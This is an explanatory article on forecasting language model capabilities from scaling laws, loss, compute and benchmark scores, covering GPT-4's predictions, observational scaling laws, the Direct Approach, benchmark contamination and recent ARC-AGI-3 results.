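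Different types of post-training can also turn the same base model into quite different systems. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on example solutions lowered average scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model also increased the range of school mathematics problems the model could solve in 32 attempts. When applied after fine-tuning, it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

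Loss remains a useful predictor if the training recipe stays fixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests this with chess models that learn from human games, then from written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how often the finished models were right on their first attempt. The link between perplexity and capability therefore holds beyond base models, at least in one controlled setting. This is consistent with the graph experiments, where KL divergence was also a good guide for small numbers of attempts.

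The chess models also gained more from additional reinforcement learning if they had pretrained on more tokens, with the gain growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Suppose one model scores 20% and gains 4 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, while another with more pretraining scores 26% and gains 6. After a hundredfold increase, they score 28% and 38%, so the gap has grown from 6 points to 10. A forecast that added the same improvement to every base model would leave the gap at 6 points.

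The researchers combined this pattern with a scaling law of Hoffmann's form to predict results from model size, pretraining tokens and reinforcement learning compute. Under the combined law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same general pattern, with longer pretraining leading to better scores and steeper gains. This test covered only one model size and one subject, so the constants from chess may not apply elsewhere.

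Base-model loss is harder to interpret when models reason at length before answering. Errors accumulate over more tokens in a longer solution, so the loss-based bound on the number of attempts needed gets worse. But users often care only about the final answer, which many solutions can reach. If a model gives each of 1,000 correct solutions a probability of 0.0005, it gets the right answer half the time, even though each solution appears only about once in 2,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore also define coverage for the final answer alone, which is never worse than coverage for the whole solution and can be much better. Loss on a written solution measures only how probable that solution is, so it can underestimate a model that would reach the same answer another way.

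## How well the whole chain forecasts frontier models

A forecast for a frontier model has to combine several of these links, usually without the control over data and methods that researchers had in the experiments. OpenAI has made such forecasts for its own model, and it knew exactly how the model was trained. Everyone else has to work from public benchmark scores and estimates of compute.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

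OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts based on much smaller models trained with the same methods. One was for GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, whereas Gadre and colleagues extrapolated over a 300-fold range. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. The final loss lay very close to the curve, although the report gives no figure for the error.

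The other forecast was for HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α/C^k

C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Krajewski and colleagues later used a similar formula, but they took the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging the logarithms of the pass rates on each problem. Suppose a model solves one problem on 90% of its attempts and another on 10%. Its overall pass rate is 50%, but its average logarithm is −1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. An accurate forecast of the average logarithm therefore doesn't give the ordinary HumanEval score.

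OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in a chart. They were almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The formula needs a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. This excludes abilities that small models lack completely, which are probably the ones developers would most like to predict. OpenAI also reports that on a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction.

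### Extrapolating across developers

Outside researchers can't train a series of smaller versions of GPT-4, so they have to combine results from different developers' models. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen did this with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into scaled compute, which is the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split between parameters and tokens.

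For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the refit of Hoffmann's law, a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is the 8-billion-parameter model's scaled compute. This loss estimate ignores differences in the kind of data and in methods, so it only combines model size and amount of data into one number.

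Owen fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. His predictions of overall benchmark scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points when he extrapolated over a tenfold range of compute, and by more over longer ranges. A forecast also needed some models whose scores had already begun to rise. On individual tasks, his error was below 10% for more than half, but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options.

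An average error of 6 points is too large for ranking competing models, but it may be small enough for estimating when models will master a benchmark. Owen extrapolated that scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, could pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, and would have roughly a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### A few dimensions of capability

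Two developers can spend the same compute and end up with very different models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore measured capability from benchmark scores and treated compute separately. The study used about 100 public models, and its main analysis covered 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way, such as Llama 2.

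They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of eight benchmark scores that explained the most variation between models. The leading combination was close to an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly reflected programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

An observational scaling law then has two parts:

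capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

score on another task = σ(β × capability + constant)

Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The constants in the lower formula are the same for all families, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Rosetta Stone scale. The full law uses three capability values for each model, but the leading one is enough to show how much families differ. This table is calculated from the published fits:

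| Family | Capability gained from ten times the compute | Capability at 10²³ FLOP | Compute Llama 2 would need to match it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.3 × 10²³ |

The last column is a kind of effective compute, with Llama 2 as the reference. The gaps between families change with scale because the families' slopes differ. Some of the difference in slope probably comes from the benchmarks, because the OPT family includes many small models, and scores barely move while models are close to guessing.

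Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent. They fitted it to models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, or a quarter of that for the two arithmetic tasks, and predicted the scores of stronger models. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Task | Prediction from compute | Prediction from capability |
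|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them about four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well. In another test, they used the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which take many steps. The typical error was 1.5 points on one set of these tasks and 6 points on another, but each test had only one or two held-out models.

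These results show that scores on familiar benchmarks predict scores on other tasks much better than compute does. However, the prediction requires the new model's benchmark scores, so it can't be made before the model exists. Forecasting a future model requires first extrapolating its family's capability from compute, and a new training recipe may change how fast capability rises with compute. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that their law doesn't account for benchmark questions that leaked into training data.

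### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to interpret loss without using benchmarks at all. Their method, known as the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert can't tell from human work. They assume that such a model would be at least as competent as the people it imitates. The calculation has four steps:

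1. Use a scaling law to predict the reducible loss, which estimates the KL divergence between human text and the model.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the probabilities of both and starts with no opinion about which one produced a text. Each token changes the judge's log-odds by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. For human text, the average change per token is the KL divergence.
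3. Calculate how many tokens the judge needs to reach a chosen level of confidence. For 90%, the average is about 1.76 ÷ KL.
4. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because real people notice less than an ideal judge.

The result is the model's k-performance, the number of tokens an expert needs to identify its writing. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats under Hoffmann's published scaling law, so an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens. A person with a slowdown factor of 50 would need about 360.

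Epoch AI used the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a guide to how long a model's writing would have to pass as human. Its staff estimated the slowdown factor in an internal poll, which gave a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. The following calculation shows how much the answer depends on that guess and on the scaling law:

| Slowdown factor | KL divergence allowed (nats per token) | Compute needed, Hoffmann's published law (FLOP) | Compute needed, refit (FLOP) |
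|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 290 | 0.091 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ |

Under the published law, the slowdown factor alone changes the estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude. The differences are so large because k-performance rises very slowly with compute. Under that law, passing as human for ten times as many tokens takes about 3 million times the compute. Switching between the two versions of the law changes the middle estimate by a factor of about 100, even though both describe largely the same training runs.

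Epoch AI combined the method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median forecast was 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch presented this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' overall view. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) used the same approach and estimated that a model able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

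### Objections to the Direct Approach

Even if the method works, it gives only an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can play Go extremely well without playing like a person. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, which can make them more competent without making them better imitators. Epoch AI lowered its estimates to allow for this, but the size of the adjustment was another judgement.

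Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant but questioned the constant slowdown factor, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. He thinks people are more likely to misread some of the evidence and update in the wrong direction.

Sempere also asks what happens if a model's output is almost perfect but occasionally contains an obvious giveaway. This matters because the scaling law measures loss on human text, while the judge has to recognise the model's own writing. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability at every token to continuations that no person would write. Its loss on human text rises by only about 0.01 nats, but it makes such a mistake about once every 100 tokens when it generates text. A judge could identify it far sooner than the loss would lead us to expect, so the estimate of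 compute may not be a safe upper bound.

The method also assumes that a scaling law fitted to general web text applies to scientific papers and continues to hold over many more orders of magnitude of compute. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge most of these uncertainties and propose an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Until someone runs this experiment, the method is more useful for explaining what a small difference in loss means than for predicting a date.

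### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

Post-training can greatly change a model's scores without changing its pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the best score that developers can expect after post-training. They used scores from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute so that 98% of models should score below it.

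At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA (difficult science questions). Base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training raises scores more.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure barely penalises curves that are too high, since even a curve that predicted a perfect score for every model would be only 2 points off. On a separate measure that does penalise them, the average error for newer models was about 21% lower than for a flat line that ignored compute,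 so knowing the compute helped only moderately.

Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only at compute levels the earlier models had already covered. The results are therefore evidence that the relationship lasts over time, but they don't show that it extends to larger models. They also evaluated about 2,400 models missing from the original collection, released up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks.

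Mathematics was the main exception, because the best attainable score kept rising. In a separate analysis by model size and date, the estimated best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the MATH questions, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 54% figure at 10²⁴ FLOP is probably much too low for the latest models. A developer using these curves would need to update them often for skills that post-training is still improving quickly.

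### Leaked questions and training on the test task

Benchmark contamination makes forecasts look wrong or right for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. A model that would normally answer 60% of a test's questions correctly scores 64% if it has memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. This four-point gain is not much smaller than Owen's average forecasting error. OpenAI left BIG-Bench out of GPT-4's results after discovering that parts of the benchmark had accidentally entered the model's training data.

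*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find leaked questions. The search covers exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. Outsiders can't run such a search on a closed model, so they have to look for signs of contamination in its scores.

Zhang and colleagues checked for leaked questions using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. If its questions had leaked into training data, models released afterwards should have done better on them than their scores on an older mathematics test, MATH-500, would predict. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). This check can't rule out a small effect. It would also miss contamination if the later models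 had seen more of MATH-500 too, since that would raise both scores.

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a benchmark without including any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. It makes comparisons between models misleading, although it isn't cheating. For example, OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and GPT-4 then scored 92% on the GSM8K test. A model with the same compute and general ability might have done worse without that data.

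If newer models receive more of this preparation, they will seem to use compute more efficiently. This could partly explain both the difference between model families in Ruan and colleagues' results and the rise in mathematics scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that apparently sudden gains in ability gradually disappeared as models trained on the task. They suggest fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before comparing them. This is practical for open models, but outsiders often can't fine-tune closed ones in the same way.

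### Missing information about frontier models

Outsiders rarely know enough about a frontier model to apply the chain of predictions to it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Its chart of the successful forecast of GPT-4's loss shows the smaller models' compute only as fractions of GPT-4's, so nobody else can use it to calculate the loss expected from a given number of FLOP. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 also appear not to have published figures for training compute, loss and data.

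Independent estimates can partly fill the gap for compute. A threefold error in the compute estimate would change the predicted reducible loss by only about 16% under Hoffmann's exponent. But outsiders can't measure a closed model's perplexity unless its developer provides token probabilities.

Compute is also becoming harder to interpret. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. This comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

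A forecast based on the final run's compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 set a new high on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks much as the Rosetta Stone scale does. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected, or slightly better, for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. The relationship between pretraining compute and performance seems to have held while developers found ways to improve their models with less compute.

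### A test on unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of generalisation than most benchmarks because the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5% for a leading AI model. It later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

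General progress over this period was much steadier. Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. An average over many benchmarks can therefore stay near its trend while the score on a single new one rises from almost zero to well over half. The March score was too close to zero to forecast from reliably. Developers may also have worked on this kind of puzzle after the benchmark appeared, so the rise doesn't necessarily measure how much better models had become at unfamiliar tasks in general.

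GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information it receives and keeps. The 62.7% score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. On the same day, it reported 99.9% for the same model with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. Training compute, the efficiency of the training methods, perplexity and training data were the same in both tests, so a forecast based on them could not have predicted the 37-point difference.
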